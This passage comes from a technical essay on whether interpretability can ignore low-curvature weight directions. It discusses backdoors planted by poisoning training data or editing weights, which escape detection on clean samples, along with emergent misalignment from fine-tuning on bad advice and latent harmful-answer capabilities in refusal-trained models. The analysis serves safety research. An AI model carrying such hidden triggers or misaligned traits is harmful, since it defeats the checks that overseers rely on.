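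For facts, the second reading is clearly better. But the experiment doesn't show how flat the relevant directions are. The edit deleted everything below the 60 per cent cut at once, and the facts may have depended on directions just below it, where the curvature was still substantial. The result therefore doesn't rule out discarding only directions with almost no curvature, although the rare direction in the first table shows that such directions can matter too.

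Large models may contain many directions of this kind. *Why Larger Models Learn More* reports that, among models of different sizes trained on a mixture of synthetic tasks, smaller models use their neurons for frequent or simple tasks, while larger models also have room for rare ones. In the teacher–student experiment of Matveev and colleagues, extra neurons mostly added degeneracy, but the network had only one task to learn. If a network had many rare tasks to learn, some of the extra directions could look just as flat even though the network uses them.

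The difference matters for model editing. *CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC, but to write new information into a model's low-curvature directions and so preserve its existing capabilities. If those directions already hold rare facts, an edit could overwrite some of those facts while barely changing the model's average performance.

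## Behaviour on inputs the training data never contained

If a direction matters on a fraction p of the inputs, with curvature k there, its average curvature is pk. When the training data contains no such inputs, the average is zero however large k is, so no choice of tolerance will keep the direction.

In the two-weight network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a weight that has no effect on the training loss can still determine the output on other inputs. In training, x₁ is 1 or −1, x₂ is 0 and the correct answer is 0, so w₁ goes to 0 and changing w₂ affects neither the loss nor the behavioural loss. The input (1, 1) is off-distribution, meaning that the training distribution never or almost never produces it. On this input the output is w₁ + w₂, which equals w₂ because w₁ is 0. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no", the sign of w₂ decides the answer.

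The main objection to discarding flat directions generalises this case:

1. The training data constrains a network's outputs only on the inputs it contains.
2. Some weight directions therefore preserve every output on the training data but change the outputs on other inputs.
3. An explanation should also hold on those other inputs, especially if someone wants to use it to argue that a network is safe.
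4. An explanation that leaves out everything the training data leaves free can therefore fail where people need it.

Someone who only wants to explain behaviour on the training distribution can reject premise 3. Premise 2 is true of the two-weight network, but it matters less than it seems to if w₂ is zero, because leaving out a zero weight doesn't change the output on any input. Whether the free weights can be ignored therefore depends largely on what values they have in practice and how they got them.

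### Where off-distribution behaviour comes from

Some of a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data comes from random starting weights that training never changed. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that these weights make a two-layer network sensitive to such inputs when only its first layer is trained and the training data doesn't vary in some input directions. Gradient descent never changes the part of each neuron's weights that lies along these missing directions. If a fraction *a* of the neurons are active and a fraction *b* of the input directions are missing, then with high probability the output's slope along the missing directions is at least √(*ab*/2), which is about 0.35 when *a* and *b* are both one half. When enough directions are missing, a small step along a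 single line in input space can flip the network's answer on any input that resembles the training data.

Language models contain an exact counterpart of w₂. A model has a row of weights, called an input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and uses that row only when the token appears in the text. Developers often choose the vocabulary using different text from the training data, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched open models for such tokens and counted one as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent on prompts that make an ordinary token very likely. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Putting one in a prompt can make a model invent things or produce garbled text.

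Off-distribution behaviour can also come from what a network has learned. Suppose the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ = 3x₁ in every training example. A network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then fits the data perfectly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and (0, 1/3) use only the second. On the new input (1, −3), the first pair gives 1 and the second gives −1. The two pairs differ along (3, −1), a direction that leaves every training output unchanged.

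Finally, someone can plant the behaviour deliberately. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. In the original two-weight network, let x₂ = 1 stand for the trigger, and suppose that someone adds it to a fraction p of the training examples and changes their correct answer to 1. The average training loss becomes

L = w₁² + p(w₂ − 1)².

Training now moves w₂ to 1. The curvature along w₂ is 2p on the full training data but zero on a clean sample, which contains no triggered examples. If p is 0.001, resetting w₂ to 0 raises the loss by 1 on triggered examples and by 0.001 on the full data, but does not change it on the clean sample.

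A backdoor learned from triggered examples is therefore not flat on the full training data, although an analyst using a tolerance of 0.01 would miss it. It is exactly flat only on the clean sample. In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger may also affect outputs on clean inputs, in which case they would not be exactly flat even on that sample. If someone instead creates the backdoor by setting w₂ to 1 after training, no training example contains the trigger, so w₂ is flat on the full training data too.

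### The weight-decay reply

Bushnaq and colleagues respond to this worry that weight decay should shrink the free weights during training. Weight decay lowers the sum of squared weights, which stays the same when a layer's activations are described in rotated coordinates. It therefore shrinks the weight for a combination of activations just as it shrinks the weight for a single one. If a combination is zero throughout the training data, nothing counteracts this shrinkage, and the trained network ignores the combination when a new input makes it nonzero. In the two-weight network, w₂ and the output at (1, 1) both go to zero.

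How far the weight shrinks depends on the training run. AdamW, a widely used version of the Adam optimiser, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The table shows the fraction of a weight that remains when the weight receives no gradient and η stays at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Steps | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 74% |
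| 1,000,000 | less than a trillionth | 5% |

Training runs usually lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. Decay also never changes a weight's sign, because each step multiplies the weight by a positive number, 1 − ηλ. If w₂ starts at 0.73, it is still about 0.036 after 100,000 steps with λ = 0.1, so the answer at (1, 1) is still "yes". In a larger network, other contributions to the output would probably outweigh such a small one. Melamed and colleagues' upper bound on a network's sensitivity along the missing directions shrinks by the same factor as the weight, (1 − ηλ) raised to the number of steps.

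Embeddings of tokens absent from the training data provide a direct test. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. They found 251 tokens whose input embeddings were shorter than 10⁻⁶. None occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. Of the 251 embeddings, 250 had a length of about 3.4 × 10⁻¹², close to what uninterrupted weight decay would leave after the model's 1.2 million training steps. The reply is correct for weights that receive no gradient in a long run with ordinary decay.

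However, many models do not meet those conditions. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open model repositories for near-zero embeddings of tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found some in 67 of the 190 models that store input and output embeddings separately, but in none of the 101 that use one shared matrix for both. Training a model with a shared matrix continually lowers the probability of absent tokens, and these updates keep the tokens' embeddings at a normal size. These weights therefore affect the training loss, but training has fitted them only for predicting the token, never for processing it as input. Some developers also switch off weight decay for certain weights, as OLMo 2's developers did for embeddings.

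### Weights that the network rarely uses

Weight decay also acts on weights that the network does use. Suppose that a weight has a best value w*, and that it matters on a fraction p of the inputs, with curvature k on those. Under plain gradient descent with a penalty of ½λw², training minimises

½pk(w − w*)² + ½λw².

The slope is zero when pk(w − w*) + λw = 0, so the weight settles at

w = w* · pk/(pk + λ).

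With k = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the weight keeps 91 per cent of its best value if it matters on one input in 1,000, 50 per cent at one in 10,000, and 9 per cent at one in 100,000. Decay therefore shrinks useful weights too, and more so the more rarely they matter, so it doesn't separate them from unused ones. A backdoor trained on one example in 1,000 would survive nearly intact.

Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, gives a different result. Each step moves the weight a distance η towards its best value w*, while AdamW-style decay pulls it back by only ηλ|w|. The weight gets to within about a step of w* whenever λ|w*| is less than 1, so for λ = 0.1, |w*| must be less than 10. This holds however rarely the weight matters, as long as each step uses all the data. With small batches, only decay would act on the weight whenever a batch contained no relevant examples.

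The reply therefore covers weights that receive no gradient at all, but not those whose average curvature is merely tiny.

### What weight decay leaves open

Even after long training with weight decay, some rewritings of the network change its outputs on inputs unlike the training data. In the example where x₂ = 3x₁, a small amount of decay applied for long enough leads to weights of about (0.1, 0.3), the smallest that fit the training data. These weights have no component along the flat direction (3, −1), so removing that component doesn't change the output on any input. But Bushnaq and colleagues' rewriting disconnects one of the two related inputs, which gives weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1/3). On the input (1, −3), the trained network outputs −0.8, while the rewritten ones output 1 and −1.

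The trained network follows x₂ on this input, even though the correct answer in training was x₁. Weight decay favoured x₂ because its values are larger, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect. Decay therefore determines how the network behaves off-distribution, though not necessarily as anyone intended.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that two rules fit equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on. The team then gave them strings such as ")(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected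 them. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in models with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in models with two layers.

A small group of models instead accepted an off-distribution string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it wrongly accepts half of the strings that the model should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism from early in training that the model later learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Only one-layer models trained without weight decay behaved this way, and all the one-layer models with decay used the counting rule. This supports the reply by Bushnaq and colleagues with respect to leftover circuits, but the same experiment shows that decay does not determine which general rule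 a network learns.

Weight decay also has little time to shrink anything added to a network late in training. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained existing models for 1,000 more steps, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1. With these settings, an idle weight would keep at least 99.8 per cent of its size. Decay alone would therefore hardly shrink a backdoor added just before such a run, and it would not shrink one added by editing the finished network.

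Free weights can affect later training even when they are close to zero. Some newer language models replace part of their attention with a running memory, and multiply what they read from it by a factor that depends on the current token. When the token's embedding is near zero, this factor is too, and the normalisation in each layer then greatly magnifies the gradient. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model on Telugu text, the gradient overflowed on about a fifth of the steps, and the standard training software discarded the entire update from each of those batches. The values of these embeddings had made no difference to the original training loss, but they affected how well the model could learn a new language.

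### Networks that fit the same data by different cues

The examples with x₁ and x₂ have only two weights, but large networks can also fit the same data in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether a path of low loss can join such networks. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. This defines a mechanism by how a network responds to altered inputs, not by its internal steps.

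Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from ten categories, in a position that gave away the category. Networks trained on these images came to rely on the box, while those trained on the unaltered photographs ignored it. The straight line between the weights of one network of each kind crossed a region of higher loss, but a curved path through a third weight setting, chosen to keep the loss low, avoided this barrier. Networks along the curved path differed in how they responded to altered images, such as those with the box moved to a random place. Lubana and colleagues also state that such a path exists between any two minima of the same loss if the network has enough spare weights.

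The two networks therefore don't usually differ by a single straight direction that leaves the loss unchanged. Following flat directions in small steps, and recalculating them after each step, could still lead from a network that uses one cue to a network that uses another. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) had already reported the same connection between barriers and behaviour in text classifiers. Classifiers that behaved alike on diagnostic tests lay in the same basin, while a barrier tended to separate those that generalised differently.

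*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* also reports a harmless analogue of testing a backdoored network on clean data. The team trained a network on photographs, 60 per cent of which had the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without the box. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which pushes the network away from the original solution and makes it similarly represent images with and without the box. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of test image. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates.

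| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, different photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without a box. Only images with a box show that one of the networks still relies on it. The method that removed this reliance also needed images with a box, so it would not help someone who had only images without one.

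More recent work has found similar variety among networks with nearly equal loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that the points along low-loss paths are different functions that make different predictions on test inputs, not the same function written with different weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) followed a path between language models trained with AdamW and Muon. The loss on familiar text stayed close to a weighted average of the endpoints' losses. On other kinds of text, it fell below that average for part of the path.

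Differences between networks can also appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The final losses were within 5 per cent of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, using cities from one region at a time, and tested it on questions that mixed the two regions. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and differences in the original loss explained only about a sixth of the variation.

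Yang and Park next tried to improve two poor models by making them imitate a good one. Copying the good model's outputs on the original training text brought their predictions closer to its own, but accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at about 7 per cent. Copying its hidden activations, both before and during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent. Imitating the good model's outputs on the training data was therefore not enough to make the poor models learn as it did.

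### Dormant pathways in interpretability experiments

Researchers who care only about ordinary inputs can still run into off-distribution behaviour, because replacing an activation to find out what it does may create a combination of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common intervention methods all move activations away from their natural distribution, and analysed when this matters.

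They consider a departure harmless for many purposes if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of activation changes that leave the network's later output the same. This set is the activation counterpart of the weight directions that preserve the output, and it also depends on which cases one includes. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output but can mislead someone studying the steps in between.

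A departure from the natural activations is harmful when it switches on a pathway that is dormant in normal use. In one example, a network assigns class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive, and class B otherwise. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. These give the third unit inputs of 0, 0, −1 and −2, so its output is always zero.

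A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally identify class A stay off, but the third now receives 0.5 and switches on. The network outputs A entirely because of this third unit, which no natural activation switches on. The researcher could wrongly take this as confirmation that they have found how the network recognises class A.

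This unit outputs zero in every natural case, so changing the weight from it to the final sum does not change the loss at all. Setting that weight to zero would leave all the natural answers unchanged, but the network would then answer B in the experiment. Someone who discarded the weight as irrelevant could not explain the experiment's result.

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. With natural activations, the network chooses C only when c is above 1.25. After the intervention on the first B activation, it chooses A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above 0.75. Tests with small values of c would miss this change, and Grant and colleagues point out that testing every possible context is not feasible.

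As a partial remedy, the researchers add a penalty for moving activations away from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced these departures without making the intervention less accurate. The penalty reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, because the researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell them apart.

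## Whether latent capabilities lie along flat directions

A latent capability is something a network doesn't do by default but will do after a small change to its weights, activations or prompt. Flat directions are a natural place to look for one, because moving along them doesn't change the training loss. But saying that a capability lies along a flat direction could mean either that the weights along that direction store the capability, or that moving along it elicits a capability that other weights store.

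### Storing and eliciting

Suppose a network has learned 1,000 facts. It answers a direct question about fact i with kᵢ and an indirect one with g·kᵢ, where g is a single weight shared by all the facts. The training data contains only direct questions, so training fits every kᵢ, but the loss is flat along g. If g is 0, the network answers every indirect question with 0. Moving along this flat direction to g = 1 makes all 1,000 indirect answers correct, because the network already stores the facts in the kᵢ.

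A second network uses 1,000 separate weights to answer indirect questions, and the same training data doesn't constrain these weights either. Someone could write the facts into these weights after training, and the flat directions would then store the facts.

An explanation of the first network that leaves out g still includes the facts but doesn't show how easily a small change could extend them to indirect questions. An explanation of the second network that leaves out its free weights misses everything the network has learned about indirect questions.

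The amount of information in a change helps tell the two cases apart. Changing one number brings out everything in the first network, while the second needs 1,000 correct numbers. If a change contains far less information than the skill that appears, the network must already have had most of the skill.

Any weight change that brings out a capability must change the outputs on the inputs where the capability shows. So its direction can preserve outputs only on a probe set that excludes those inputs. The loss could still be flat along that direction on broader data if those inputs are rare, or if gains on some inputs offset losses on others, as in the one-weight network with outputs cos t and sin t.

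Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components that stored facts and arithmetic, but the model used these capabilities by default, so they were not latent.

### Random changes to large models

The most striking evidence that small weight changes can bring out capabilities comes from adding random noise. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba, in versions with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.005 to every weight and tested the changed models on several tasks. Their measure, the solution density, is the probability that the noise ε improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

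δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

The table gives the share of 500 changed models that did at least as well as the original (m = 0). In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

A share near one half is expected when the noise is too weak to do general damage. If a score changed linearly with the weights, ε and −ε would have opposite effects, so exactly half of all random changes would help, and ties push the share higher. The share may grow with model size partly because larger models tolerate this amount of noise better, but tolerance alone doesn't explain why the share of changes that raised accuracy by at least five points also grew.

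Gan and Isola also tested whether the same changes helped on every task. They ranked 500 changed models on seven tasks, including code, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result of 0 would mean that the rankings were identical, and a result of 1 would mean that success on one task did not predict success on another. The result rose with model size. The changes thus tended to improve performance on particular tasks rather than on all of them.

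Gan and Isola did not measure whether the pretraining loss stayed flat under these changes, but they argue that it could have, because pretraining averages over many tasks and the average can be flat even when performance on each task rises and falls steeply. This is the same kind of cancellation as in the one-weight network, and the changes would still show up in the behavioural loss.

Random noise is also a poor way to pick out flat directions, since it has a component along every eigenvector of the Hessian, including the steepest. To second order, noise of size σ raises the loss on average by

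½σ² × (the sum of all the eigenvalues).

With σ = 0.005, the average rise in loss stays below 0.01 only if the Hessian's eigenvalues add up to less than 800. Without that sum or a direct measurement of the loss, the experiment doesn't show that the improved models lie along flat directions.

Results from RandOpt, a training method built by Gan and Isola, show that the capabilities it brings out were already within easy reach of the original model. RandOpt generates 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.8 to 63.6 per cent. The noise contains no information about the task, so all of that information comes from the choice of copies. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys about 400 bits, roughly as much as 50 characters of plain text. That is hardly enough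 to teach the model a new skill, though it can select one the model already has, as a short prompt does.

Gan and Isola found similar evidence in a small experiment. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines, and then added noise to its weights. When given a straight line, the noisy copies continued it in many different ways that resembled the curves seen in training, and some fitted the line well. Noise had almost no effect on an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so noise could improve it very little.

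Some of the improvement on real tasks is also superficial. On GSM8K, a strict checker counts an answer as wrong unless it follows a required marker. When RandOpt improved the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Fixing the format is a clear case of eliciting an existing capability, since the original model had already worked out the answer.

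### The same gains without changing any weights

The gains may not depend on weight space. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the results and then narrowed down where the noise was needed. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, followed by selection and voting, raised accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent. Adding noise to just one component of the first layer achieved at least 85 per cent of that gain, whichever component they chose.

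They then added noise to the model's output scores, the logits, instead of to the weights. For each copy of the model, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers at every step of every answer. One copy might always be slightly more likely to write "therefore", for example, and another slightly less. As before, they kept the 50 copies that scored best on a small set of examples and took a majority vote.

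The table compares this with adding noise to the weights and with simple voting, in which the original model answers several times with ordinary random sampling and no selection. Selection was from 5,000 copies in the weight version but only 1,000 in the logit version.

| Task | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in logits | Simple voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
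| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

Adding noise to the logits worked as well as or better than adding noise to the weights on most of the reasoning tasks, but many of the differences were small. When both methods chose from 5,000 copies, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit version was significantly better in three combinations, all with reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three with other kinds of task.

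Simple voting accounts for most of the gain in this model, which suggests that the model could often reach the right answer but did not always do so on its first attempt. Selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 37.4 per cent with noise added to its weights, compared with at most 34.3 per cent with simple voting.

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order approximation. Let J(x) be the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights on input x. Weight noise of size σ then changes the logits by approximately σJ(x)ε, where ε now has a standard deviation of 1. Small weight noise is therefore a structured form of logit noise. At σ = 0.001, the scale used in their experiments, the approximation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the cases in which noise changed the model's preferred next token.

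The agreement fell to 47.2 per cent at σ = 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005, and RandOpt used noise of 0.001 to 0.003, so the linear explanation fits RandOpt's gains better than it fits the density figures. Dufour and colleagues also tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, whereas the density was highest at 32 billion. Their results do not rule out useful structure in the weight space around a large model, but the accuracy gains no longer count as evidence for it, because a model with fixed weights can produce them too.

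### One shift for every input

Ordinary fine-tuning might seem more likely than noise to add new capabilities, since it uses thousands of examples. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 language models. They began with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small update ΔW to each matrix. If z(x) is the activation entering the matrix on input x, and μ is its average over inputs, the update adds

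ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW(z(x) − μ).

Only the second term depends on the input. Keeping just the constant first term, one vector per matrix, preserved 85 per cent of the improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Keeping just the second preserved 61 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so the two terms are partly redundant.

Gröger and colleagues then directly trained a constant shift, which adds one vector per layer to the activations, whatever the input. Average accuracy was 74.6 per cent with the shift, 74.5 per cent with LoRA and 62.0 per cent without either. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift had about 40,000 trainable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million. Because the shift is the same for every question, the original network must compute whatever makes the answers differ from one question to another.

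This doesn't prove that a shift can only elicit capabilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues also trained models on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher and a lookup table, which no model could have learned in pretraining. A shift trained on such a rule did as well as LoRA, so the vectors must have stored the table, while the original network supplied the ability to use it. They therefore say that a shift elicits a capability only if the improvement extends to inputs that were absent from its training, and that otherwise it has memorised the training items.

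Tests at different stages of pretraining provide stronger evidence. Gröger and colleagues tried to make OLMo-2-7B write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for at least 40 scripts, but a constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41. The shift had the same form at both stages, so the improvement must have come from what the network learned in between.

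The team uses the same idea to explain why random noise can help. Each trained shift lies in a region of similar shifts that produce the same behaviour, and noise can bring the behaviour out by moving the activations into this region. Across nine behaviours, shifts kept at least 90 per cent of their effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, or turned by up to 34 degrees. In the models where random search worked at all, it succeeded in 17 per cent of cases in the quarter with the widest regions and in none in the quarter with the narrowest.

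A wide region differs from a flat direction, however, because its width describes how far a shift can vary once the behaviour has appeared. If the direction leading to the region were flat at the original weights, the outputs would hardly change on the way there, but a shift that makes a model answer in French has to change them.

### The curvature of a misaligned trait

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A degenerate direction would help explain this. If the model's outputs barely depended on some direction associated with misalignment, training would do little to constrain the weights along it, and fine-tuning could move them easily.

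*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this explanation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf extracted eight weight directions from the changes that fine-tuning had made in three published versions of the model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf then moved the original model's weights along each direction and used the KL divergence between the new and original predictions as the behavioural loss.

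For a small step of length t, the divergence grows approximately as

L(t) = c·t^β.

If the direction has ordinary curvature, β is 2, so doubling the step multiplies the divergence by 4. If the curvature is zero, β is higher. With β = 4, for example, doubling the step multiplies the divergence by 16. Nadaf used steps of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and estimated β from the slope on a logarithmic plot.

The median exponent was 2.001 along the misalignment directions and 2.002 along eight matched random directions. Doubling the step along any misalignment direction multiplied the divergence by a factor within 5 per cent of 4, as expected for an exponent of 2. To show that the fitting procedure could report a higher exponent, Nadaf gave it an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, and it returned 4.00. This control did not test the measurements on the model.

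These results are evidence against degeneracy, because the model's predictions changed at second order along all eight directions. The exponents alone do not show how large the changes were, though. A divergence of 0.0001t² also has an exponent of 2, yet at a tolerance of 0.01 the direction would count as flat for steps of up to 10. The size of the curvature therefore matters too, and summed over the eight directions, it was 6.92 times as large as for the random ones. Even the flattest misalignment direction had about three times the curvature of the flattest random one. Discarding the flattest directions first would therefore tend to remove random directions before these.

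A direction need not be very steep to be steeper than a random one, because the curvature along a random direction is roughly an average over all the eigenvectors, most of which may be nearly flat. Nadaf also chose the directions because fine-tuning had moved the weights along them, and harmless fine-tuning might move the weights along equally steep directions. Nadaf lists a comparison with harmless fine-tuning among those still to be done. The test covers one model and one method of fine-tuning, so it rules out the flat-direction explanation only for this trait, in these directions of this model.

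A separate experiment suggests that fine-tuning elicited the trait instead of creating it. Nadaf compared the original model's activations on the same response text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described them as cautious. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none. The model could therefore already represent a reckless speaker before fine-tuning on bad advice. Nadaf has not measured how far this activation direction overlaps with the eight weight directions, so treating them as parts of one mechanism is an interpretation.

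Blocking a group of these activation directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but three attempts to edit the trait out of the weights failed. A trait can therefore be hard to remove from the weights even though the directions that produce it are not flat.

### Weights behind harmful answers

Removing weights is another way to find out where a capability lies. Models trained to refuse harmful requests usually keep the ability to fulfil them, which makes it a latent capability. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that this ability depends on. They scored each weight W by

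I = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by approximately −I. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, for instance, I is −0.01, and removing the weight raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.01. The team selected the weights whose removal would raise this loss most, left out any that also scored highly on ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

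Removing between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the weights sharply reduced harmful generation in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. In the smallest model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen weights from each matrix, with a similar distribution of sizes. This had almost no effect on harmful generation or on anything else.

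Removing the selected weights left general ability largely intact on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The largest drop was in following instructions. The models also refused more often, even when asked harmless questions about finance. These refusals don't fully explain the decrease in harmful generation, because it also decreased when the team prevented the models from refusing.

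The selected weights seem to be needed for turning harmful knowledge into an answer, rather than for storing it. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and further training largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers. The weights are not enough on their own, since a model that kept only these weights would not work.

When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove factual recall, other abilities declined roughly in proportion, so not every capability separates as cleanly. The separation they did find was clearer in models trained to refuse than in their pretrained versions, which suggests that safety training helps to create it.

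The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Removing selected weights before fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the activation directions during fine-tuning eliminated the narrow behaviour as well. Orgad's team found that the weights behind emergent misalignment were different from those behind harmful answers, since removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment.

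None of this measures curvature, because the score I is a first-order estimate and removing a weight is a much larger step than a test for flatness requires. The selected weights also matter little on ordinary tasks partly because the team left out those that mattered most there. Even so, the comparison with the random set shows a risk in ignoring whatever has little effect on ordinary inputs. On most of the general tests, the model performed about as well without the selected weights as without the random ones. Someone who relied on those tests could dismiss both sets as unimportant, although the selected weights are essential to how the model produces harmful answers.

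## Which inputs should count

The general tests could not reveal the weights behind harmful answers because they contained no harmful requests. Any finding that a direction is irrelevant likewise applies only to the inputs used to test it. Different ways of choosing those inputs protect against different mistakes.

### Every possible input

The safest rule is to discard a direction only if it changes no output on any input. Matveev and colleagues relate this rule to the functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent weight directions that change some output to first order on any one finite probe set. The two-weight network has a functional dimension of 2, so there is no direction to discard.

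A direction that passes this test can be left out without losing any information about the outputs, even on a trigger that nobody has thought of. But few directions are known to pass. In the largest digit classifier that Matveev and colleagues trained, at least 52,970 directions preserved the outputs on the probe set. Only 320 are guaranteed to preserve them on every input, one from the rescaling symmetry of each hidden neuron. There may be more, for example if two neurons are exact copies. In the attention head with 131,072 value and output weights, the change of basis accounts for about 3 per cent of the directions.

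Testing can't establish that a direction leaves the output unchanged on every input, because there are too many inputs. A small language model that reads 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10^2,400 possible inputs. This requires a proof, and proofs are available mainly for symmetries of the architecture. The rule also treats random strings of tokens the same as ordinary sentences, so a direction that slightly changes the output on one meaningless string can't be ignored. For this reason, Matveev and colleagues consider exact symmetry too narrow a standard for understanding how a network performs its task.

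### A wider probe set

A less demanding option is to compare outputs on a large sample. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that a random sample of n inputs contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance of including it, n must be about 3/p.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance of appearing in 10,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
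| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

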